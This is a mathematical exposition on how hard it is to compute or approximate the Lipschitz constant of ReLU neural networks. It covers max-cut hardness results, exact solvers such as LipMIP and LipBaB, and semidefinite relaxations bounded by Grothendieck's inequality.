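
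### How close is too close?

MAX SNP-hardness alone doesn't specify the error that fast methods can't beat, which could be as small as a thousandth of a percent. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (Håstad, 2001) gave the first substantial figure by proving that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum cut within any factor smaller than 17/16. The best earlier factor in its comparison was 72/71, an error of about 1.4%. The 17/16 factor also applies to the formal constant, because the constant of the network built from C equals the maximum cut. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee, for every network, an upper bound that is less than 6.25% too high.

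The theorem shows that, in round numbers, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose maximum cut is at least 1,700 from graphs whose maximum cut is barely above 1,600, even when the graph is known to be one of the two kinds. A method whose upper bound was always at most 5% too high could distinguish them, because it would return at least 1,700 for the first kind and at most about 1,680 for the second.

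Håstad starts from systems of equations, each of which requires the sum of three 0/1 variables to be even or requires it to be odd. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly, but a few wrong equations can make elimination fail. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where almost all the equations can be satisfied at once from systems where barely more than half can, and a random assignment satisfies half on average.

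The proof turns the equations into a cut problem by replacing each one with a small graph, called a gadget, from earlier work by Trevisan and colleagues. For one of the two kinds of equation, the gadget adds 8 to the maximum cut if the equation holds and at most 7 if it fails. For the other kind, it adds 9 if the equation holds and at most 8 if it fails. Swapping 0 and 1 in all the variables exchanges the two kinds, so the larger gadget is never needed for more than half of the equations. With N equations, half of each kind, the maximum cut is about 8.5N if nearly all the equations can hold at once and about 8N if only half can. The ratio of these two values is 17/16.

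An algorithm might find the size of the best cut without finding the cut itself. Håstad points out that his theorems apply to algorithms that output only the number. This matters for Lipschitz bounds because a certificate uses the value but not the worst-case pattern.

A small change to the network raises the threshold. Adding the row of column sums to C itself, instead of to the doubled matrix, makes the formal constant twice the cut norm of C. The positive entries of Cy mark the arrows that lead from "on" vertices to "off" ones, so this cut norm is the maximum directed cut, which counts only the arrows from the first group to the second. Håstad's factor for directed cuts is 13/12, so computing the formal constant to within about 8% is also NP-hard. Alon and Naor obtained the same factor for the cut norm.

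For undirected max-cut, 17/16 was for 25 years the best hardness factor proved assuming only P ≠ NP. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) still listed it as the best in August 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a large set of proofs by an internal model. One of them, *A Direct Proof of Optimal Max-Cut Hardness* (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.9% of the maximum cut unless P = NP. Goemans and Williamson's 1995 algorithm guarantees that fraction, which settles how well a fast algorithm can approximate max-cut.

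The new theorem holds for simple graphs with unweighted edges, which the network construction starts from, so the threshold for the formal constant rises to at least 1/0.879, or about 1.138. If a network's formal constant is 425, a method that must be fast on every network cannot guarantee an answer between 425 and 480. The same release contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which raises the threshold further, to the Grothendieck constant K_G.

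The constant is not much easier to approximate for sparse networks. If no vertex of the graph has more than D edges, then no hidden unit has more than D nonzero weights. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) shows, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that this limit on edges raises the fraction of the maximum a fast algorithm could guarantee by at most the order of (log D)²/D, which approaches zero as D grows.

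### Networks for which the constant is easy

The simplest easy case is a network with few inputs or few hidden units, where one can try all 2^min(d, h) settings of the smaller set. Wang and colleagues did this for a trained network with 16 hidden units in 4.8 seconds. Each additional unit doubles the time, so at the same speed 32 units would take between three and four days, and 64 units about 43 million years. The method runs in polynomial time if the size of the smaller set grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the larger. Punnen and colleagues proved that the problem is again MAX SNP-hard if the smaller size can grow as any fixed root of the larger, such as the tenth root.

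Having few inputs makes the problem easy only because the network has a single hidden layer. Li and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network is APX-hard even with one input.

A matrix A of low rank is also easy, however many inputs and units there are. Suppose A has rank r, so that A = PQ with P of size d × r and Q of size r × h. For a sign vector s, unit j should be on when the j-th entry of Aᵀs is positive. That entry depends on s only through the r numbers in Pᵀs. Each unit therefore divides an r-dimensional space into two halves, one where it should be on and one where it should be off, and h units cut the space into at most

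2 × [C(h−1, 0) + C(h−1, 1) + … + C(h−1, r−1)]

regions, where C(n, k) is here the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Only one pattern per region needs checking. At rank 1 there are two patterns: turn on all the units with positive entries in Q, or all those with negative entries. A thousand hidden units give 2,000 patterns at rank 2 and just under a million at rank 3. For any fixed rank, the number grows like a fixed power of h, so the method runs in polynomial time, as Punnen and colleagues also proved for their bipartite problem. The power rises with the rank, though, and at rank 10 a layer of 256 units already has more than 10¹⁶ candidate patterns.

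Some sign patterns also make the problem easy. The best labelling is quick to find if flipping the signs of some inputs makes every entry of A positive, or more generally if the full graph, including the extra node, is balanced. If only the edges at the extra node break the balance, one can fix that node's label and find the other labels with a minimum-cut algorithm.

When a network is built from a graph, a cycle of L edges in the original graph becomes a cycle in the network's graph with exactly L negative weights. All the network's cycles are therefore balanced if and only if every cycle in the original graph has even length, which means the original graph is bipartite. In that case all of its edges can be cut at once. The triangle is the smallest graph for which this fails, since its only cycle becomes one with three negative weights.

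### Does this apply to trained networks?

The hardness theorems concern methods that must succeed on every network. If P ≠ NP, then for any exact method there are networks on which its running time grows faster than every fixed power of their size. The theorems do not establish which networks these are, how common they are, or how large they must be before the running time becomes impractical. They also do not rule out methods that are slow on some networks, accept a larger error, or handle only a restricted class of networks. The larger error can still be bounded. For the cut norm, Briët's *Lecture Notes on Applications of Grothendieck's Inequality* gives both a hardness theorem and a fast algorithm, due to Alon and Naor, that always reaches at least 56% of its value.

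The networks in the proofs also differ greatly from trained ones. Each input feeds exactly two hidden units, with weights +1 and −1, and all the output weights are equal. A digit classifier typically connects every pixel to every hidden unit, with weights of many different sizes. Its constant could in principle be much easier to compute or approximate. There is a little evidence of this from small networks. Wang and colleagues computed the formal constant by brute force for trained networks with 8 and 16 hidden units, and the upper bound from their polynomial-time method was less than 6% too high. That is better than any fast method can guarantee in general. But the constant is easy to compute for a network with 16 units anyway, and they had no exact value to compare with for the larger networks.

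Trained networks can't be assumed to be easy just because they are not contrived. None of the easy cases obviously covers a typical image classifier, which has hundreds of inputs and hidden units and weights of both signs. Its matrix A may be close to one of low rank, but enumeration is already impractical at rank 10. Hardness also doesn't always depend on carefully designed graphs. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) studies how good an upper bound on the maximum cut a fast algorithm can certify for random graphs in which every vertex has three edges, or every vertex has four. Under an unproved assumption, it shows that this bound has a limit on typical graphs and locates the limit up to an error in the third decimal place.

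That result is about upper bounds on the formal constant, which are harder to prove than lower bounds. Any single pattern gives a lower bound, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no other pattern gives a larger value. A search may well find the pattern with the largest value for a trained network in seconds without proving that it is the largest.

Trained weights are neither worst-case nor random, so theorems about those cases don't establish how hard the exact value is to compute for a trained network. The best evidence comes from running the methods on trained networks. Worst-case hardness applies more directly to certifying networks that other people supply, because a supplier could choose weights that encode a hard graph.

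## Is the true constant any easier to compute than the formal one?

The true constant is in general at least as hard to compute as the formal one, and much harder for networks with only a few inputs. It can be smaller than the formal constant because it leaves out the patterns that no input produces.

### How far apart the two constants can be

Like ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1) has a true constant of 1 and a formal constant of 2. Its first unit is on when x > 0 and its second is on when x < −1, so they are never on together.

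The ratio grows with the number of units. Take a network with one input and 101 hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) − … + 2ReLU(x − 100)

Its graph is flat to the left of 0 and then zigzags with slopes of 1 and −1, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant is 101, which comes from turning on only the units with positive output weights. No input turns on only those units, because the units switch on in order from left to right.

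With one hidden layer of h units, no two of which switch at the same boundary, the formal constant is at most 2h times the true constant K. Crossing the boundary of unit j, at a point where no other unit switches, changes the gradient by the j-th column of A. The gradients on both sides have an ℓ1 norm of at most K, so the column has a norm of at most 2K. The formal constant is at most the sum of the h column norms, and so at most 2hK. For the zigzag, 2h is 202, twice the actual ratio.

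### When they agree

If the rows of W are linearly independent, every pattern is reachable. To produce a pattern y, we look for an input at which every "on" unit receives +1 and every "off" unit receives −1:

Wx + b = 2y − 1, or Wx = 2y − 1 − b,

with 1 again the vector of ones. When the rows of W are independent, Wx can equal any list of h numbers, so a solution exists for every y. The true and formal constants over the whole input space are then equal, whatever the biases. Independence requires at least as many inputs as hidden units. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units has enough, and generic weights satisfy the condition.

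The constants also agree if no output weight is negative, even with far more units than inputs. Let s be the sign vector that attains the formal constant, and let x = Ms for a very large M. The biases don't matter at x, and unit j is on if its weights have a positive inner product with s. Because its output weight is not negative, this is also the condition for the j-th entry of Aᵀs to be positive, so the units that are on at x are the ones needed to attain the formal constant. (Entries equal to zero don't affect the value.) The argument fails with mixed output weights, because the units with negative weights are on exactly when they need to be off. The two constants can therefore differ only if the output weights have mixed signs and the rows of W are dependent, as in both examples above.

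This gives a short proof that the true constant is at least as hard to compute as the formal one. For any matrix A with columns a₁, …, a_h, we can build the network

g(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(a_h·x).

The network g has the same matrix A as the original network and so the same formal constant, but its output weights are all 1, so its true constant equals its formal constant. In the two-unit example, g(x) = 2ReLU(x), whose true constant is 2. A fast method for true constants would also compute every formal constant, so every hardness threshold for the formal constant applies to the true constant of networks with one hidden layer.

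### When inputs must stay in a box

Independent rows guarantee that some input produces each pattern, but that input may be nothing like an image. We can add a second input to the two-unit example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 1)

The rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) are independent, and the formal and true constants are both 2. The input (0, 20) turns on both units, but x₂ cannot be 20 if it is a pixel brightness between 0 and 1. When both inputs stay between 0 and 1, the second unit receives at most 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and is always off, so the true constant over this box is 1.1.

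Restricting the inputs can also rule out some combinations of on and off units, even when each unit can switch. On the interval from 0 to 1, ReLU(x − 0.6) and ReLU(0.4 − x) are each on for some inputs, but no input turns both on. A linear program can easily check whether a single pattern occurs in a box, because the conditions on x are linear inequalities, but the number of patterns makes it hard to test them all.

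If every altered image must have valid pixel values, the Lipschitz constant over the box of valid pixel values is enough for certification, because the straight line between any two points in the box stays inside it. For a network with more inputs than hidden units, restricting the inputs like this is usually the only way the true constant can be lower than the formal one.

### Approximation with two hidden layers

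Virmaux and Scaman (2018) gave the first hardness result in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proving that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. The proof did not cover the ℓ∞ norm or rule out a good approximation.

Two years later, Jordan and Dimakis ruled out good approximations for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, using networks with two hidden layers. Their proof turns any graph into a network whose true ℓ∞ constant is the size of the graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edges between them.

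The network has one input for each vertex, and its first hidden layer clips every input to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one unit for each vertex. Its bias is so low that the unit is on only when its own vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1. The units of two neighbouring vertices therefore can't be on together, so the active units always correspond to an independent set. If a vertex has three neighbours, its active unit has a slope of 1 or −1 in four inputs and an output weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The contributions never cancel, because when two active units share a neighbour, both have a slope of −1 in that neighbour's input.

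In a path of three vertices, the largest independent set is the two ends. Near the input (1, −1, 1), the units for both ends are on and the gradient is (½, −1, ½), which has norm 2. The worst-case inputs always lie inside the cube from −1 to 1, so restricting the network to that cube does not make the problem easier.

Maximum independent set is one of the hardest problems to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis conclude that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c), for any c > 0, where N is the size of the network's description. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

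Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a simpler argument that rules out every factor. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network g with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere. Applying one more ReLU to the output gives ReLU(g(x)), a network with two hidden layers. If g is never positive, this function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is positive. A method that was always within a factor of a million would still have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, and would therefore solve the original problem. (Froese and colleagues count the output as a layer, so their "3-layer" networks have two hidden layers.)

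With one hidden layer, it is always possible to approximate the true constant to within a guaranteed factor. When no two units share a boundary, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A is at least the true constant and at most 2h times it.

### Few inputs

When the number of inputs d is small, trying all 2^d sign vectors is a quick way to compute the formal constant of a network with one hidden layer. The time is proportional to 2^d times the size of A, so doubling the number of hidden units only doubles it. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d, meaning that d affects only a separate factor in the running time and not the exponent on the problem's size.

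The true constant does not seem to have this property. Froese and colleagues proved that computing it exactly for one hidden layer is NP-hard, and also W[1]-hard with respect to d, for every ℓp norm including ℓ∞. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. They also showed that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent of the network's size in the running time must grow in proportion to d.

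Listing the network's linear regions one by one achieves this growth. Each of the h units divides the input space with a hyperplane, creating at most C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, d) regions in total, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k units. With two inputs and a thousand units there are at most 500,501 regions, which a computer can list. With ten inputs there can be about 2.7 × 10²³, whereas computing the formal constant of the same network requires checking only 1,024 sign vectors.

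Their hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all neighbours of one another. The network has one input for each colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex. Small groups of hidden units act as detectors. Each colour has a detector that responds only near values that represent a vertex, and each pair of colours has one that responds only if the two selected vertices share an edge. The pairwise sums of the numbers that represent the vertices are all different, so a detector can recognise an edge from the sum of two inputs.

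There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 detectors. An additional input shifts all of them at once, and each active detector can contribute a slope of 8T in that direction. If the k vertices exist, all the detectors can be active together and the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If they don't, at least one detector is inactive at every input and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, the two values are 288 and 280. The relative difference shrinks as k grows, so this construction rules out exact computation but not an approximation within, for example, 5%. The number of inputs is k + 1 however large the graph is, so a small input dimension doesn't make the problem easy.

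Froese and colleagues study the largest norm of a point in a zonotope, which is the set of all vectors Ay with every entry of y between 0 and 1. They name a Lipschitz problem after the norm of the input change, but they name a zonotope problem after the norm to be maximised. The formal constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is therefore an ℓ1 problem on a zonotope, which can be solved by trying 2^d sign vectors. There is no such shortcut for Euclidean perturbations. Several groups independently proved in 2026 that the zonotope problem is W[1]-hard for the ℓ2 norm, and two of them proved the same for the ℓp norm for every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity.

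### One input and many layers

With a single input and one hidden layer, the true constant is trivial to compute, because h hidden units split the input line into at most h + 1 regions. Extra layers make this harder, because a deep network can fold the line exponentially many times. Li and colleagues used folding to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor below 22/21 for networks with one input.

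Their construction begins with the tent function ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two teeth, a third copy gives four, and n copies give a sawtooth with 2ⁿ straight pieces. The network needs only two units per layer.

The proof encodes MAX-2SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause has the form "this or that". It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal parts, one for each way of setting the variables. The network combines sawtooths to compute one signal per variable, which has a single tooth of height 1 on each part where the variable is true and is zero elsewhere. Teeth on the same part coincide, so the maximum of two signals acts as a logical "or" and has a tooth wherever at least one of the two variables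 is true. Adding the signals of all the clauses gives a tooth on each part whose height is the number of clauses satisfied by that setting.

Each tooth has a width of 1/2ⁿ and so a slope of 2ⁿ⁺¹. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is

2ⁿ⁺¹ × (the largest number of clauses that can hold at once).

For example, take the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". All three hold if a is false and b is true. With two variables each tooth has a slope of 8, so the constant is 3 × 8 = 24. A percentage error in the Lipschitz constant is the same percentage error in the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied, and Håstad had proved the hardness factor of 22/21 for MAX-2SAT.

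Froese and colleagues extended this result to every approximation factor, again for networks with a single input and no limit on depth. Their network extracts the digits of its input one by one and feeds them into a second network that checks a logical formula.

| Source | Norm of the input change | Hidden layers | What is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virmaux and Scaman | ℓ2 | one | the exact value |
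| Froese and colleagues | every ℓp, including ℓ∞ | one | the exact value, even with few inputs |
| Jordan and Dimakis | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | two | any factor up to nearly the size of the network's description |
| Froese and colleagues | every ℓp, including ℓ∞ | two | any factor, even with few inputs |
| Li and colleagues | one input, so the norms coincide | no fixed limit | any factor below 22/21 |
| Froese and colleagues | one input, so the norms coincide | no fixed limit | any factor |

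### Why the formal constant can still have a good approximation

Semidefinite programming approximates the formal constant of any network with one hidden layer to within a factor of 1.783. The theorems that rule out approximation to within any factor are consistent with this, because they concern the true constant of networks with at least two hidden layers.

Even with one hidden layer, a good approximation of the formal constant may be a poor approximation of the true one. For the zigzag network, the approximation guarantee allows any value from 101 to about 180, while the true constant is 1. Certificates based on such a value are still correct, because it is a valid upper bound, but the bound is at least 101 times too large. If no output weight is negative, the two constants are equal and the factor of 1.783 holds for both.

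### Exact solvers

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the true constant over a box or another bounded region with flat sides. It does this by solving a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. For one hidden layer, the steps are as follows.

1. For each hidden unit, find a lower bound Lⱼ and an upper bound Uⱼ on the sum zⱼ that it receives anywhere in the region. If both have the same sign, the unit never switches and needs no variable.
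2. For every other unit, introduce a variable yⱼ that is 0 or 1, and require (1 − yⱼ)Lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ yⱼUⱼ. If yⱼ = 1, the sum cannot be negative, and if yⱼ = 0, it cannot be positive.
3. Write the gradient as Ay, and use another 0/1 variable for the sign of each entry whose absolute value is needed.
4. Maximise the sum of the absolute values.

Step 2 is the only place where the input x appears. Without it, the program computes the formal constant. (The inequalities printed in the paper's appendix are stricter than these. They exclude every input at which some unit receives a sum between −1 and 0, so a program that used them could return too small a value.)

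In a deeper network the gradient contains products of a 0/1 variable and a changing quantity, as each layer switches parts of the next layer's gradient on or off. If g is between L and U, four linear inequalities express the product v = yg exactly:

g − U(1 − y) ≤ v ≤ g − L(1 − y) and Ly ≤ v ≤ Uy.

The constraints force v = g when y = 1 and v = 0 when y = 0. The solver first lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound, and then fixes them one at a time. It can skip any branch whose upper bound is below the best value found so far.

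Jordan and Dimakis ran LipMIP on an eight-core desktop computer. For networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, it took 69 seconds on average to find the exact constant over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. It took 363 seconds for random networks with 16 inputs and only 32 hidden units over the whole unit cube. The larger region probably explains much of the difference, since fewer units have a fixed state there.

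Stopping the computation early gives a valid upper bound, but on the random networks it saved little time unless a large error was acceptable. The bound was still 92% too high after 133 seconds and came within 10% only after 356 of the full run's 363 seconds. On networks trained on artificial data, the bound was 70% too high after 15 seconds, and the exact answer took 60 seconds.

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, keep the products as quadratic constraints instead of replacing them with linear inequalities. Their program tracks an input x and a perturbation of size 1 through the network. The input determines which units are on, and the perturbation passes only through those units. Maximising the change in the output gives the constant. This form needs no bounds Lⱼ and Uⱼ, and it does not fix how the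 solver relaxes the products. They give no running times.

They also examine boundaries, where a unit receives exactly zero and the program may count it as on or off. For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x − 1, both units receive zero at x = 1. The program can count both as on and return 2, although the true constant is 1. Requiring every unit to be a small distance ε away from its boundary corrects the answer to 1. But a large ε can exclude whole regions, so in general this version gives a lower bound. The bound rises to the true constant as ε shrinks if no unit receives exactly zero throughout a region. For almost all weights and biases, the two versions give the same answer once ε is small enough. LipMIP relies on the same condition.

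*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) takes a third approach, repeatedly splitting the input region into parts and computing an upper bound on the gradient's norm in each. The largest of these bounds holds for the whole region, and further splitting lowers it until it equals the exact constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1), the first bound is 2 because it allows for both units being on at once. Splitting at x = 0 gives one part where the first unit is on and the second is off, so the slope is exactly 1, and another where the first is off, so the slope is at most 1. The constant is therefore 1, and no further split is needed.

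*ExLipBaB* (2026) extends this method to other piecewise linear networks, including those that use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of units. It can start from the entire input space, so it also computes global constants. If stopped early, it returns a lower and an upper bound. The hardness results still apply to its worst-case running time. Froese and colleagues point out that these results also cover sparse networks with small weights, since each hidden unit in their one-hidden-layer constructions has only a few nonzero weights of moderate size.

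## How good an answer can semidefinite programming guarantee?

For a network with one hidden layer, a semidefinite program (SDP) gives an upper bound that is at most about 1.78 times the formal constant, however many inputs and hidden units the network has. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller factor for every network. The factor is the Grothendieck constant K_G, whose exact value is unknown, though mathematicians narrowed it down considerably in 2026.

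### From signs to unit vectors

The formal constant is half the maximum of sᵀB(t, τ), where every variable is +1 or −1 and B is the matrix A with its row sums appended as an extra column. On a line, +1 and −1 are the only unit vectors. The relaxation allows unit vectors in a space of many dimensions instead, with a vector pᵢ for each input, a vector qⱼ for each hidden unit, and a vector q₀ for the extra node. The product of two signs becomes the inner product of two vectors, which can be any number from −1 to 1:

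maximise ½ Σ bᵢⱼ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩ over all unit vectors pᵢ and qⱼ.

The maximum is an upper bound on the formal constant because pointing each vector one way or the other along a single line reproduces any choice of signs and gives the sum the same value as those signs do.

The new problem is much easier because only the inner products matter. We can collect them in a symmetric matrix X with one row and one column for each of the d + h + 1 nodes. A symmetric matrix is a table of inner products exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀXz is never negative for any real vector z. The vectors have length 1 when the diagonal entries of X are 1. The relaxation is therefore

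maximise ½ Σ bᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, where X is positive semidefinite with ones on its diagonal.

This is a semidefinite program. Its objective is linear and its feasible set is convex, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Alon and Naor note that known algorithms come within any error ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units, X has 1,041 rows and about 540,000 free entries.

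The overestimate comes from replacing numbers with vectors. For fixed vectors qⱼ, the best pᵢ points in the direction of the sum of bᵢⱼqⱼ over j and contributes the length of that sum. In the original problem, half of this sum is a number, the slope of the network in input i. In the relaxation the slopes are vectors, and the SDP adds up their lengths. Vectors at an angle to one another cancel only partly, so these lengths can add up to more than any activation pattern allows.

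The triangle network, ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂), has a formal constant of 2. Its row sums are zero, so the extra node plays no part, and the SDP value is

½ (‖q₁ − q₂‖ + ‖q₂ − q₃‖ + ‖q₃ − q₁‖).

With signs, this is at most 2, as before. Three unit vectors in a plane can be at 120° to one another, so that each difference has length √3 and the total is 3√3/2, or about 2.60. The SDP therefore overestimates the constant by 30%. For the network with two inputs and three hidden units from the derivation of the max-cut problem, the SDP value is about 4.06 and the formal constant is 4. The best vectors for its two inputs are about 130° apart, whereas opposite signs correspond to 180°.

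Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used the same SDP in 2018. They wrote it with a symmetric matrix and a factor of ¼, and Wang and colleagues checked that the two versions always give the same value. Raghunathan and colleagues used the relaxation as a heuristic for a hard quadratic problem, without bounding how far its value could exceed the maximum, and Wang and colleagues later added that bound.

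### A certificate that anyone can check

The SDP value is guaranteed to be an upper bound only at the true maximum. If a solver stops early, its current matrix X may have a value below the formal constant. For example, the identity matrix satisfies all the constraints and has a value of 0.

Every SDP has a partner, the dual program, which approaches the same value from above. Here the dual assigns a number αᵢ to each input and a number βⱼ to each node on the other side of the graph, including the extra node. The numbers have to satisfy

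Σ αᵢsᵢ² + Σ βⱼtⱼ² ≥ sᵀBt for all real vectors s and t,

where t now has an entry for the extra node. If all the entries are +1 or −1, the squares equal 1, and the inequality becomes

sᵀBt ≤ Σ αᵢ + Σ βⱼ.

Half the sum of the numbers is therefore an upper bound on the formal constant. The dual program looks for the smallest such sum, but any numbers that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, even if the solver stops early. The condition is that the symmetric matrix with αᵢ and βⱼ on its diagonal and the entries of −B/2 elsewhere is positive semidefinite. A standard matrix factorisation can test this, so there is no need to trust the solver.

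For the triangle, we can assign √3/2 to each of the three inputs and three hidden units, and 0 to the extra node. The condition holds because the largest singular value of A, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, is √3. The bound is half the sum of the assigned numbers, ½ × 6 × √3/2 = 3√3/2. The vectors at 120° achieve the same value, so both they and this assignment are optimal. If the solver had stopped at 0.9 instead of √3/2 ≈ 0.866, the bound would have been 2.7, which is slightly looser but still valid.

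Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their output may violate the condition slightly. If the matrix's most negative eigenvalue is −δ, adding δ to every αᵢ and βⱼ corrects the violation and raises the bound by δ(d + h + 1)/2. For the digit classifier with 1,041 nodes, a violation of 0.001 adds about 0.5 to the bound, which is little if the constant is in the hundreds. A rigorous certificate also has to allow for rounding errors in the computed eigenvalue.

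One can even skip the solver. Giving all the inputs one number and all the other nodes another, and choosing the best pair, leads to the bound

½ × (largest singular value of B) × √(d(h + 1)).

In the example with two inputs and three hidden units, this is about 4.52, compared with 4.06 for the best dual solution. For the triangle, whose extra column is zero and can be left out, it already equals the SDP value.

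The primal and the dual always have the same optimal value here. Wang and colleagues deduce this from the identity matrix being strictly feasible, a standard condition for the two values to be equal. Their tool, GeoLIP, includes both programs, but its dual has a different form. It starts from a perturbation and uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. A multiplier λⱼ enforces this constraint for each hidden unit. Substituting λⱼ = uⱼ²/(2βⱼ), where uⱼ is the unit's output weight, turns one dual into the other. The advantage of the perturbation form is that it extends to networks with more layers.

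### Grothendieck's inequality

In 1953 Alexander Grothendieck proved a theorem in functional analysis that limits how much vectors can gain over signs. In matrix form, it says that there is a constant K such that, for every real matrix M of any size,

the maximum of Σ mᵢⱼ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩ over unit vectors ≤ K × ‖M‖∞→1.

K_G is the smallest constant for which this is true. Applying the inequality to B and halving both sides gives the guarantee of Wang and colleagues:

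formal constant ≤ SDP value ≤ K_G × formal constant.

They used the bound K_G < 1.783, which dates from the 1970s. Peng (2026) proved the best current bound, K_G < 1.77988, in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*.

For example, the SDP value for one class score of a digit classifier with 256 hidden units is 425. This places the formal constant between 238 and 425 without testing any activation patterns. Certified radii are inversely proportional to the constant, so the SDP certifies at least 56% of the radius that the exact formal constant would give. This guarantee requires the extra node. Without it, the SDP bounds the ∞→1 norm of A, which can be up to twice the formal constant, so the SDP value is only guaranteed to be within a factor of about 3.56 of the formal constant.

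The factor K_G can't be reduced by a cleverer analysis of the same SDP, because some networks come arbitrarily close to it. Take any matrix M and let m₁, m₂, … be its columns. The network

f(x) = |m₁·x| + |m₂·x| + …

needs two hidden units for each column, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Its row sums are zero, its formal constant is ‖M‖∞→1, and its SDP value is the maximum for M over unit vectors. The network therefore has exactly the same ratio as the matrix, and by the definition of K_G there are matrices whose ratio is as close to K_G as one likes. All the output weights are 1, so the true constant equals the formal one and the SDP overestimates both.

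The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a network that is easy to check:

f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| = 2 max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

This is twice the ℓ∞ norm of x, so its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 2. The SDP maximizes ‖q₁ + q₂‖ + ‖q₁ − q₂‖ over unit vectors q₁ and q₂. The maximum occurs when the vectors are perpendicular and both terms equal √2, so the bound is 2√2, which is 41% too high.

### Rounding the vectors back to signs

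We can also use a solution of the SDP to choose an activation pattern to try. The simplest way is to cut the space with a random hyperplane through the origin and label each vector +1 or −1 according to the side it lies on. We then turn on the hidden units whose label matches that of the extra node, and compute the ℓ1 norm of Ay for the resulting pattern. Every hyperplane gives a lower bound on the formal constant, so we can draw many and keep the pattern with the largest norm.

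For the triangle, any line through the centre that misses all three vectors separates one of them from the other two. The corresponding pattern has one or two units on, and every such pattern attains the constant, 2. The rounding therefore gives a lower bound of 2, and the SDP gives an upper bound of 2.60.

Proving that rounding works for every matrix is harder. A random hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so if their inner product is x, the expected product of their labels is (2/π) arcsin x. In expectation, each term therefore keeps its sign and at least 2/π (about 64%) of its size. If all the terms were positive, the total would keep at least that fraction too. However, the terms of the Lipschitz problem have mixed signs, and Alon and Naor point out that cancellation can greatly reduce the total even if each term keeps most of its size. Suppose that 100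 terms with weight 1 have inner product 0.1, and six terms with weight −1 have inner product 1. The total is 10 − 6 = 4. Rounding shrinks the first group to about 6.4 and leaves the second at 6, so the expected total is only about 0.4.

What rules out such a collapse is that the vectors are optimal. The argument begins by expanding the expected product in powers of x:

(2/π) arcsin x = c₁x + c₃x³ + c₅x⁵ + …

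All the coefficients are positive. They add up to 1, because the expected product is 1 at x = 1, and the first is 2/π, or about 0.637. The cube of an inner product ⟨p, q⟩ is itself an inner product of two unit vectors, which one obtains by listing all the products of three coordinates of p and doing the same for q. Let V be the largest possible value of Σ bᵢⱼ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩. Since no unit vectors can exceed V, replacing every inner product in the sum by its cube gives a total between −V and V, and the same is true of the fifth and higher powers. The expected total after rounding is therefore at least

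(c₁ − c₃ − c₅ − …) V ≈ (0.637 − 0.363) V ≈ 0.27V.

*Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) gives this short argument in a form that covers many other rounding rules. Alon and Naor obtain the same 0.27 for hyperplanes by a different calculation with Gaussian averages. Because some choice of signs must give at least the average value, the 0.27 guarantee already proves a version of Grothendieck's inequality, with the constant 1/0.27, or about 3.7.

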